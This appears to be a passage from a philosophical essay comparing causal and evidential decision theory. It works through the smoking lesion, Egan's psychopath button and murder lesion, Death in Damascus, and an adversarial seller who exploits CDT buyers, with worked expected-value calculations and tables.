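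They also describe a computer program that gives the driver the best plan and then offers him a button. If he presses it, a new program continues with a different, fixed probability at this exit and any later one. The button gives him causal influence over the next exit, so he faces a new decision problem with a new best plan. Pressing it can look attractive even if he has never pressed it before, but this doesn't show that the original plan was irrational for the original problem. Suppose the new program continues with probability 1/3. If he presses the button a quarter of the time, he gets 1.375 on average instead of 1.333. With this plan, CDT values pressing and not pressing equally, at 5/3 each, so the best plan is ratifiable again. His temptation to press the button was partly justified.

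### Which credences break the result?

Let a be the driver's credence that he is at the first exit. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving is worth 4(1 − a) and continuing is worth 1 + a. These are equal only when a is 3/5. He prefers to leave when a is below 3/5, for example at 1/2, and to continue when it is above.

The halfer's rule gives a different answer because it divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits the driver reaches on that trip. A third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds reach both, so his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3. The only ratifiable plan under this rule is to continue with probability about 0.743, which is worth about 1.316, slightly less than the best plan.

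Piccione and Rubinstein present this rule as a reasonable alternative, but they show that it can cost money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone faces a decision once or twice, and she forgets the first occasion. Each time, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if she faces the decision only once and costs $1 otherwise. Halfers put the probability of one occasion at 1/2, so they accept every time. They win $1.10 half the time and lose $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. This isn't a Dutch book, because the loss isn't guaranteed.

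CDT's success in the driver's case therefore depends on a disputed theory of belief. What anyone knows about the driver is irrelevant, because his payoff depends only on the exits he takes.

### How far the method extends

Most predictors, and most people who resemble the agent, are not exact copies of her. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still find the best policy if she assigns some credence to being each part of the world that depends on her policy. They define the best policy as the one with the highest expected payoff given that she follows it, which is an evidential standard.

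They prove that she can have suitable credences whenever the function linking her policy to the behaviour of these parts has a well-defined slope everywhere. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when shifting it towards any act produces no positive initial rate of change in its expected payoff. The best policy always meets this condition. If the dependence is continuous but has sharp corners, she can approximate it with more and more simulations, and the best policies in these approximations approach the best policy in the original problem.

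The condition only rules out small improvements, so bad policies can meet it too. Cooper and colleagues imagine identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora makes her choice twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then on each occasion Theodora cooperates with probability

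1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

If Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority with probability 5/6, there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea's credence in being a simulation would be 6/7. Her best policy would be to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. CDT can endorse that policy, but it can also endorse never cooperating, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability of about 0.36, which is her worst available policy at about 1.68.

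The method also requires Dorothea to care about her own sentence even when she thinks she is probably a simulation in Theodora's head. The selfishness objection applies to her as much as it did to Neal's participant.

When the dependence can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable assignment of credences makes the best policy ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues count an assignment as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, sees her act as making the copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to being in a situation that her policy rules out.

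A simple example shows how the jump causes trouble. Suppose a predictor checks an agent's code twice and empties the opaque box only if both checks detect some chance, however small, that she will take both boxes. The checks are never wrong, so her best policy is to take one box with certainty. If she follows it, both checks pass, and changing the result of one would not remove the million. But if she is the real agent, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so under CDT she should deviate. Her choice could save the million only at the second check, after the first had failed, and that never happens under this policy.

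The results also require the separate parts to randomise independently. If Neal's three simulations used the same random numbers, they would all vote the same way, and the best policy would be to always take one box. But if an agent held the other votes fixed, her own vote would not change the majority. Under CDT, she would therefore take both boxes, even with a credence of 3/4 that she was a simulation.

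In the usual versions of this approach, the agent can suspect she is a copy only if the copy sees what she sees, so visible differences between them cause trouble. If twins wear shoes of different colours, each knows which one she is, even if they still choose alike. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent assign credence to being something whose observations differ from hers. This allows much broader uncertainty than that of Neal's participant, who is unsure whether she is real only because nothing she can see would tell her.

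There is also no single correct set of credences for a given problem. The 75% predictor could run a simulation every time, then fill the box with probability 0.75 if the simulation one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. The agent's credence in being the simulation would then be 1/2 instead of the thirder's 1/3, although the predictor's record and CDT's advice would be the same. If she knows how the predictor works, she has a reason to prefer one figure. If the predictor uses no simulation, her only reason to adopt either figure is that CDT then recommends the policy she would have chosen in advance.

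## Can a hidden cause of the choice replace the predictor?

If a gene or a brain lesion influences both a choice and an outcome, the two can be correlated even though the choice does not cause the outcome and nobody predicts the choice or copies the agent.

### The smoking lesion

In the best-known example, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smokers get cancer more often because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Susan would rather smoke, whether or not she will get cancer.

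Suppose that smoking has a utility of 2 for her and cancer has a utility of −100. Cancer develops in 90% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else, and 60% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 5% of non-smokers. The probability of cancer is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.544 if she smokes and about 0.055 if she doesn't. Under EDT, the expected utility is 2 − 54.4 = −52.4 for smoking and about −5.5 for not smoking, so she should abstain. Under CDT, her credence in the lesion is the same for both acts, so smoking is better by 2.

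Statisticians call this pattern confounding. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* draws it as a diagram with arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer. CDT evaluates smoking as if it were set from outside, which would not change whether Susan has the lesion. The paper calls the problem relatively uncontroversial, and the usual verdict is that Susan should smoke. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in 2007), Andy Egan reports that examples like this converted him and many other philosophers to CDT.

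This agreement is surprising, because Newcomb's problem has much the same structure and still divides people. One explanation is that readers imagine the lesion giving people a taste for cigarettes. Susan already knows whether she has that taste, so by the tickle defence her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and EDT also lets her smoke. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a forum post about Egan's paper, imagines a lesion that also makes people rationalise their way into smoking, so that choosing to smoke is further evidence of the lesion. The commenter thinks Susan should then abstain, for the same reason that she should take one box in Newcomb's problem, but admits that this is less intuitive without a predictor. The popular verdict is therefore clearest in the version where EDT agrees with it, so the case is weaker evidence against EDT than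 it first appears.

### When the hidden cause makes the act harmful

Egan turns the smoking lesion into a problem for CDT by changing what the hidden condition does. In the original case, Susan's lesion causes cancer whether or not she smokes. In Egan's cases, the condition makes people likely to perform an act and makes that act bad for them.

In the psychopath button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that he is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so under CDT he should rely on his present confidence that he isn't one and press.

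In the murder lesion, Mary is considering shooting her rival, Alfred. She is a good shot, but a certain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have it, and they miss. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, uses these payoffs:

| | Mary has the lesion | Mary does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If c is Mary's credence that she has the lesion, then under CDT the expected value of shooting is −30c + 10(1 − c) = 10 − 40c, which is above zero when c is below 1/4. Mary doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, and CDT recommends shooting. But if she decides to shoot, she learns that she is the sort of person who shoots, and c rises.

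Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot and for Paul to press. He argues that, of two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless the unlikely good outcome is good enough to justify the risk. He reports that nearly everyone shares his intuition about Paul, but some people don't share it about Mary. He thinks CDT goes wrong in both cases because it ignores what an act reveals about the agent's circumstances, though ignoring this gave the right answer for Susan.

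In another of Egan's examples, you have a time machine and want to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. You could steal it before the fire or try to prevent the fire. If you haven't made up your mind, you may believe that an attempt to prevent the fire would succeed, since you have expert help and plenty of time to prepare. But you also know that the fire happened, so any attempt you actually make will fail. CDT relies on your belief about how an attempt would go, so it can recommend trying to prevent the fire even though you know you would be unsuccessful if you did try.

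Unlike a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty, Mary will probably regret her choice if she shoots.

### Ratifiability

Neither of Mary's options is ratifiable, because each stops looking best once she is sure of choosing it. Suppose she thinks 70% of people who shoot have the lesion, compared with 10% of people who refrain. If x is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.1 + 0.6x, and the value of shooting under CDT is 6 − 24x.

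| Her credence that she will shoot | Her credence in the lesion | CDT's value for shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −18 |

Shooting looks better by 6 if she is sure she will refrain, but refraining looks better by 18 if she is sure she will shoot. EDT avoids this problem because it compares −18 for shooting with 0 for refraining, whatever she expects to do.

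Jeffrey's repair of EDT relied on a similar idea but compared acts by their value as news. Bas van Fraassen found a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the repair fails. In his version, any outside influence that would stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other as well. Even after a final decision to confess, a prisoner would count his own silence as good news about the other prisoner, so only silence is ratifiable by Jeffrey's standard. Sobel doubts that anyone could make this story plausible, since a stroke that stops one prisoner from confessing is unlikely to affect both. The problem doesn't arise under CDT, because news about the other prisoner doesn't change what an act can cause.

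### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Causalists reply to Egan that Mary shouldn't stop thinking after her first calculation, because her inclination to shoot is evidence about the lesion. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, if she starts with a credence of 0.1 that she will shoot, shooting looks better, so the credence rises. Once it passes 0.25, refraining looks better, so the credence falls. If her adjustments become small enough, she settles at 0.25, where both acts are worth 0.

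In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Armendt uses this process in what he calls the Simple Response. CDT ranks acts by the agent's current beliefs. He argues that Egan takes a recommendation based on Mary's initial beliefs and criticises it using beliefs she acquires later, when CDT no longer recommends shooting. Armendt also thinks the intuition against shooting comes from stopping one step into the deliberation. At that point Mary suspects she has the lesion, so refraining looks better. But if she then becomes confident that she will refrain, shooting looks better again.

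Causalists disagree about whether she has to reach the settled state. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person would always be in it. Joyce holds that she must use all the free information available before she acts, and that her own inclinations keep giving her more until her beliefs settle. On Armendt's view, CDT's recommendations are correct at every stage, and she may act early if thinking longer has serious drawbacks. He adds that anyone who recognises that deliberation will end in a tie can skip the rest and just pick an act.

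This answers the charge that CDT recommends an act Mary expects to be worse. But it doesn't give Egan the verdict he wanted, because shooting is still permissible at the tie.

How she breaks the tie also matters. If she tosses a coin, the result is no evidence about the lesion, so her credence stays at 1/4 and shooting is still worth 0. But if something in her brain breaks the tie, the lesion may influence her choice. Suppose 70% of the people who shoot after breaking the tie this way have the lesion. On average, the people who shoot this way lose 18, although each of them thought the two acts equally good a moment earlier. Armendt accepts that an agent in an unstable problem may foresee regret, but he doesn't count this against the act.

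One commenter on the forum post connects Egan's cases to what epidemiologists call the effect of treatment on the treated, which is a treatment's average effect on the people who would take it anyway, rather than on everyone. People who shoot lose 18 on average by shooting, and the commenter objects that CDT neglects this information. In Susan's case, smokers gain 2 by smoking on the same measure, so it supports both of Egan's verdicts. But it doesn't remove the instability, because each group would have done better on average by doing what the other group did. People who refrain would have gained 6 on average by shooting, since only 10% of them have the lesion.

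Refraining is also safe, since it is worth 0 with or without the lesion. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that CDT has particular trouble with unstable problems that include a safe option. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT favours the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. Causalists can therefore either allow for risk aversion or reject the wish to play safe because they think risk aversion is irrational. When Mary is sure she will refrain, shooting offers a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 30. Refraining is ratifiable only if she would turn down that gamble, and she would have to be very averse to risk to do so.

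### Is the button any worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem?

Arif Ahmed, who rejects CDT for other reasons, thinks Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against it. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. In the later *Push the Button*, he argues that the intuition about Egan's case conflicts with the transitivity of preference, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

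The argument uses a second button, B, that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing B is no evidence of psychopathy, but it costs a small fee. These payoffs come from Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book:

| | The agent is a psychopath | The agent is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

1. If the only options are B and doing nothing, someone who is confident that she isn't a psychopath should press B. Both theories agree on this.
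2. If she has to press A or B, A is better by 1 in both columns. Pressing A is evidence of psychopathy but doesn't cause it. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore press A.
3. If A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A is better than doing nothing. But A and doing nothing are Paul's options, so Paul should press the button.

Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts a similar chain of reasoning but argues in the opposite direction, that because pressing the button is clearly irrational, two-boxing must be irrational too. Noonan adds that Paul can't justify pressing with the dominance argument used for two-boxing, because pressing is better than refraining only if he is not a psychopath.

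Schwarz rejects the third step because the value of pressing A depends on what else the agent can do. If she has to press A or B, CDT makes her confident that she will press A. She then concludes that she is a psychopath and expects −90. If her options are pressing A and doing nothing, she settles on a 10% credence that she will press A and a 10% credence that she is a psychopath, so pressing A is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. If all three options are available, she ends up with the same credences, and pressing B is worth −1. Her preferences are transitive within each problem. They only seem to conflict if we assume she has the same beliefs about herself in all three.

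Noonan anticipates part of this reply. He grants that an agent who is convinced she will press A must think that doing nothing would be better than pressing B, but he denies that she can lose her original reason for preferring B to doing nothing merely because A is available. But that reason was her confidence that she is not a psychopath, and finding herself inclined to press A gives her evidence that she is. Schwarz's argument is therefore stronger, at least for agents who can observe their own deliberation. Another causalist paper, *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues instead that the button is not a counterexample, given what causalists already accept about Newcomb problems.

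Schwarz also objects to the beliefs that Egan's story gives the agent. If CDT is correct and recommends pressing, an agent who knows that she is rational knows that she will press, so she can't be confident that she is not a psychopath. She could start with the beliefs in the story only if she expected to choose irrationally, and it isn't clear that standards for ideally rational agents apply to such an agent.

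Ahmed objects that an agent who is indifferent between doing nothing and pressing can't be 90% confident of doing nothing unless she has given up her agency. Schwarz compares this agent to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which could resolve to eat from one without preferring it. But the donkey will be content with either stack, whereas if Paul resolves to do nothing, pressing looks better as soon as he becomes confident that he will do nothing. Schwarz therefore suggests that some chancy process below the level of conscious reasoning makes the final choice. Deliberation has removed the recommendation to press, but if only psychopaths press, everyone for whom this process selects pressing still dies.

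### A hidden cause outside the agent

In Sobel's popcorn problem, the hidden cause is a subliminal signal that the cinema flashes only when it has popcorn. Nobody predicts, copies or opposes the moviegoer, and he has no hidden trait that determines his payoff.

Suppose that going is worth 10 to him if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and that staying is worth −1 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Neither act is better in both states. Suppose also that his credence in popcorn is 0.95 given that he goes and 0.01 given that he stays. Under EDT, going is worth 9 and staying is worth −0.01. But if he thinks there is only a 1% chance that he will go, his overall credence in popcorn is about 0.02. Under CDT, going is then worth about −9.6 and staying about −0.02, so he should stay.

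Deliberation makes this advice more stable, because the surer the moviegoer becomes that he will stay, the less likely he thinks it is that there is popcorn left. Unlike Mary's inclinations, which undermine themselves, his reinforce themselves, so going is ratifiable too. If he had started out more than about 50% confident that he would go, CDT would have recommended going. It gives the sensible answer here because he starts with good reason to think that the popcorn has sold out.

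Sobel thinks that decision theorists paid too much attention to dominance because they started from Newcomb's problem. In his view, the important points are that EDT and CDT disagree and that CDT's choice is rational, and both are true in the cinema example. He suggests that nobody would have tried the tickle defence if someone had noticed this earlier.

### Does a common cause predict the choice or interfere with it?

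Talbott argues in *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* that cases like Susan's are not standard Newcomb problems, because a gene that influences a choice resembles a predictor who interferes with the decision instead of forecasting it. He thinks properly qualified versions of causal and evidential decision theory agree about such cases.

This is plausible if the lesion bypasses deliberation. Suppose it makes Susan's hand reach for a cigarette whatever she has decided. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion but deciding to smoke is not, so an EDT agent who evaluates her decisions can decide to smoke. Neal likewise rules out interference in Newcomb's problem. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, he requires that examining the participants not alter their thinking, except in mundane ways such as making them bored.

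But a lesion could also work through deliberation, for instance by making some arguments seem more convincing. Susan's decision would then be evidence of the lesion, even though the lesion hadn't overridden her reasoning. A commenter on the forum post points out that the prediction in Newcomb's problem also depends on an earlier state of the agent. That state leads to the agent's choice and, through the prediction, to the money, so the causal diagram has the same structure as Susan's.

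Another commenter imagines a malicious being that examines Susan as an embryo and predicts whether she will smoke. If it predicts that she will, it gives her a lesion that is likely to cause cancer and has no other noticeable effect. Smoking and the lesion are still correlated, but now because of the prediction. Talbott's claim therefore fits some common-cause cases and not others, and we can't tell from statistics about smokers which kind Susan faces.

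### Is a lesion or a character trait a mind reader?

Mary's case passes the swap test if the lesion's effect on her aim is separate from her reasoning. If we replace her decision procedure with another that has the same policy and leave the lesion alone, her hand shakes as much as before. The case also passes the access test, because nobody needs any information about her before she chooses. But it depends on Mary not knowing whether she has the lesion. If a scan told her, CDT would recommend shooting if she didn't have it and refraining if she did, and her choice would be stable either way.

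The test is harder to apply if the lesion is part of her reasoning, because replacing the procedure might then cure her shaking hand. Critics have also used the murder lesion against FDT, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that FDT gives the right verdict once the case is described correctly.

The moviegoer's case passes both tests even more easily. Whether there is popcorn doesn't depend on what he is like, and the cinema flashes the same signal at everyone. Information travels from the environment to the agent. In Sobel's alternative version, the manager stocks popcorn according to a forecast of who will buy it. That requires some information about customers, but their past purchases might be enough.

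The psychopath button comes closer to mind reading, because psychopathy depends partly on how someone thinks and feels. Suppose two people would press the button in exactly the same circumstances, one out of callousness and the other after carefully estimating how many lives it would save. If the button kills only the callous one, the case fails the swap test. Whoever built the button also needs a way to identify psychopaths, although psychiatric interviews and records might be enough without a brain scan.

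The difficulty for CDT remains if the button targets a gene instead of a psychological trait. Suppose it kills carriers of a gene that makes people more likely to press buttons but has no other effect on how they think. Paul is confident that he doesn't carry the gene, and equally confident that only a carrier would press. His payoffs and credences are the same as before, but identifying the button's targets now takes only a blood test.

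## How well must an adversary predict in order to profit?

A seller can make money from any customer who follows CDT if she can predict, with slightly better than 50% accuracy, which of two boxes the customer will buy. She may be able to predict this well from the customer's past choices. By contrast, nobody would earn anything by building Egan's button, however it identified its targets.

### Death, a coin and an envelope

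The best-known adversary in this literature is Death, who waits in either Damascus or Aleppo to kill a traveller. In Gibbard and Harper's original version of Death in Damascus, he predicted her choice weeks ahead and wrote the city in his appointment book. Under CDT, the surer she is that she will stay in Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa. She can deliberate until the two acts tie, as Mary can in the murder lesion, but unlike Mary she faces an opponent who chose his place in order to catch her.

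Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* adds a merchant who sells tosses of a coin that even Death can't foresee. If the agent pays the fee, the coin decides which city she goes to. Suppose survival is worth 10 to her and the fee is 0.1. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) reproduces Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends paying. If p is her credence that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo is worth 10p and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − p). These average 5, so at least one of them is always worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 4.9. EDT recommends the coin, because she will almost certainly die if she picks a city herself and has an even chance of surviving if the coin picks for her.

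In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give the agent a safe option instead of a coin. An envelope contains $40, and a reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between two boxes. If she expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put all $100 in the other. If she expected the agent to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The expected values of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box usually get nothing.

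Two-boxers explain why they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor gave them less money to choose from. That excuse is much weaker here, because the envelope and the boxes contain $140 in total whatever the Frustrater predicts (Borchert 2023, *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*).

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the adversary charges for the boxes so that she makes a profit. She offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and for now he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict. The table shows what he gains or loses after paying for the box.

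| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that she predicted box 1 and box 2, and let p₀ be his credence that she predicted neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, the two probabilities add up to

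(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, and under CDT buying it is worth at least

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Refusing is worth nothing, so CDT recommends buying. But whichever box he buys, there is a probability of 0.75 that she predicted it and left it empty. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

The two results differ because CDT ignores what his choice reveals about the prediction. EDT takes this into account and recommends refusing.

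Longer deliberation doesn't help the CDT buyer. He ends up undecided between the boxes, with a credence of 1/2 that each is full, and buying either one still looks 50 cents better than refusing. He also can't use Lewis's reply that there was no million to get, because at least one of the boxes always contains $3, so he could have gained $2 every time.

### How small an edge is enough?

A seller who picks a box at random will be right half the time. Suppose that a better seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, and that she puts X dollars in a box instead of $3. CDT is sure to recommend a purchase if the better box is worth more than its price even when the buyer is evenly split, which means that

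1/2 × X > 1, or X > 2.

The buyer loses money on average if

(1/2 − ε) × X < 1, or X < 2/(1 − 2ε).

Any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) therefore works, and such a sum exists for any ε above zero, but not for zero itself. At 55% accuracy, for example, ε is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22. If she puts in $2.10, under CDT the better box is worth at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 to the buyer, who in fact loses $0.055 on average, since 0.45 × $2.10 − $1 = −$0.055.

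| Seller's accuracy | Sums that work | Sum she uses | CDT's value for the better box, at least | Buyer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | $2.10 | $0.05 | $0.055 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

The seller earns more by putting less money in the boxes. As the sum falls towards $2, her average profit per box sold rises towards 2ε dollars, which is 10 cents at 55% accuracy and 2 cents at 51%. With such a small edge, she needs many sales to profit reliably. At 55% accuracy, with $2.10 in the boxes, she needs about 360 sales before her expected total profit equals one standard deviation of that total. At 51% accuracy, with $2.02 in the boxes, she needs nearly 10,000.

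These losses wouldn't teach a committed CDT buyer to stop. He knows the seller's record from the start, and CDT recommends buying anyway.

### Paying to avoid the offer

A lucky buyer can still make money in the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the role of luck by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she says she will cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her $0.20.

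On Monday, the buyer cannot yet make Tuesday's choice. Under CDT, he treats it like any other future event and estimates its result as an outside observer would. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 looks better, so he pays and loses that amount for certain. Turning down both offers would have guaranteed that he lost nothing.

This is a Dutch book, because he accepts a guaranteed loss when he could have avoided any loss by saying no. It requires neither a perfect predictor nor a forecast of whether he will pay on Monday. The loss comes from what he will do on Tuesday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

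On a strict definition, the bookmaker in a Dutch book knows no more than the customer. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller can meet this condition if an outside predictor fills the boxes and hands them over, and the seller never looks inside.

A causalist can also point out that CDT gives different advice at different times in Newcomb's problem, where an agent should pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her but take both boxes afterwards. There, however, she loses her influence over the prediction between the two decisions. She loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has made her prediction before either decision. The only change is that CDT treats the purchase as a future event on Monday and as a present option on Tuesday. A causalist who judges each choice on its own can still accept the loss.

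Other cases exploit the same change. In one by Spencer, which Solomon discusses, an agent can collect $35 in one room or face the Frustrater in another. CDT recommends the $35 because the agent expects that in the other room she would choose a box and probably find it empty, even though she could take the $40 envelope there instead. In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, the agent can choose between two boxes now, or accept $1,000 and choose in five minutes. One box contains $1 million, and a brain scan has already detected which box she will end up taking. If the million is in the other box, CDT values choosing the better box now at $500,000 or more, but values waiting at little more than $1,000. So she turns down the free $1,000 and probably gets an empty box.

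Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which he later replaced with a revised argument, uses side bets on Death in Damascus. A CDT agent thinks she has an even chance of survival, so as part of her choice of city she will pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if she lives. Once she has chosen, she is sure she will die, so she accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if she lives. The two payouts of 3 cancel out if she survives, so she loses 0.5 whether she lives or dies. Foreseeing this loss gives her no reason to refuse the first bet, because the second will be offered either way. One commenter replies that a CDT agent might never finish deliberating, in which case she would not place the first bet.

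### Are past choices enough?

Rock-paper-scissors resembles the Adversarial Offer because a player who can predict the opponent's next move can win. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They cite an online program that predicts people's moves from their earlier moves and data on other players. By October 2020, after some 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws.

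This edge is large enough for the program's owner to profit from a bet. Suppose the owner pays a player $1.20 for each win and collects $1 for each loss. Whatever the player believes about the program's next move, the expected values of rock, paper and scissors average ($1.20 − $1)/3, or about 7 cents. At least one move must have an expected value at least that high, so CDT recommends playing it over declining the bet. If the program kept winning at its recorded rate, the player would lose an average of about 16 cents per decided round. With any prize between $1 and $1.61, CDT would still recommend the bet and the player would still lose money at that rate. The record may overstate how well the program would do in a real bet, though, since people who play for nothing have little reason to try hard.

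Much simpler machines can find such patterns. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon built one at Bell Labs that guessed which of two options a person would choose next. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice in between. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation arose, the machine guessed that he would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. It tended to win more often than it lost.

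Both machines pass the access test because their only inputs are moves and results. They also pass the swap test because a player who made the same moves for different reasons would get the same payoffs.

Lu doubts that Death could use past behaviour to predict as accurately as Ahmed's story requires. Even if someone has gone to Aleppo every Monday of her life, a warning from Death on Sunday changes what she is likely to do. Death also has no earlier warnings to learn from. If she had received many warnings and survived them all, she would have no reason to think Death a good predictor.

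This is a good objection to near-perfect prediction of a unique event, but the seller can profit with less accurate predictions, and the events she predicts aren't unique. She can make the same small offer hundreds of times and use data from other customers to predict what a new one will do.

### What if the buyer can run the same forecast?

The buyer also has access to his own past choices, so if the seller's method is public, he can run it himself before he chooses. Suppose it forecasts that he will buy box 1. He then knows that box 2 contains $3, so he buys box 2 and gains $2. If he does this every time, the seller's forecasts are always wrong. EDT also recommends buying box 2, because once he knows the forecast, his choice gives him no further evidence about what the boxes contain.

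Borchert makes a similar point about a version of the Frustrater with transparent boxes. Any reasonable person would take the box with the most money in it, so nobody could reliably predict which box people would take and also arrange the money to frustrate them.

The seller therefore needs an advantage over this particular buyer, such as data on other customers, a secret method or a faster computer. Her 75% accuracy also has to hold given everything the buyer knows about himself, including which choice he is leaning towards.

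He doesn't have to match her completely. Suppose that he can reproduce her forecast in a fraction f of the rounds and knows when he has succeeded. In those rounds he gains $2. In the others he follows CDT as before and loses $0.25 on average. He breaks even when

2f = 0.25 × (1 − f),

which gives f = 1/9. A buyer who can work out one forecast in nine has wiped out the seller's profit, unless she puts less money in the boxes. The same goes for Shannon's machine. A player who kept the same records could tell when it was about to follow a pattern, and do the opposite.

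A computer program may be less able to defend itself. If the seller has all of its code and a faster machine, she can run the program to the end and see which box it will buy. The program could try to simulate her in turn, but it would have to simulate her simulation of it, and it would run out of time. The seller uses her access to the code only to predict what the program will do.

### Tossing a coin

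A buyer who can't outthink the seller can try to be unpredictable. If he chooses by tossing a coin and she can't predict the result, he picks a full box at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die breaks even on average against any program. A causalist might say that a buyer the seller can exploit isn't following CDT properly, because a true follower would have outthought her or chosen at random.

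Oesterheld and Conitzer reject this. Anyone who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and it would be strange to conclude that no such program could follow CDT. Also, CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing the coin. Tossing it is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box. At best, tossing the coin ties with choosing a box, and an agent who breaks ties alphabetically obeys CDT and loses money.

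Ahmed's merchant prevents a CDT agent from escaping this way by charging for the coin. If the coin costs even one cent, CDT assigns buying it a lower expected value than taking the better box, and so rules it out. An EDT agent would pay almost 50 cents for it.

The seller can also punish randomising. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, this may backfire, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will also think the boxes are empty and refuse to buy. The punishment works better if she can watch him and remove the money when she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so under CDT he should not toss it, and he again has to choose a box himself.

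A seller can see a buyer toss a coin without reading his mind, but Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine one who detects the brain activity of a buyer reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" to himself. If she could foresee where the rhyme would end and punished him anyway, her offer would fail the swap test, since she would be treating him worse than someone who always reached the same box by another method. They also mention a scheme in which she doesn't observe the randomising, but promises larger sums when the buyer thinks that the boxes are probably empty. For that, she has to know how likely he thinks it is that they are empty.

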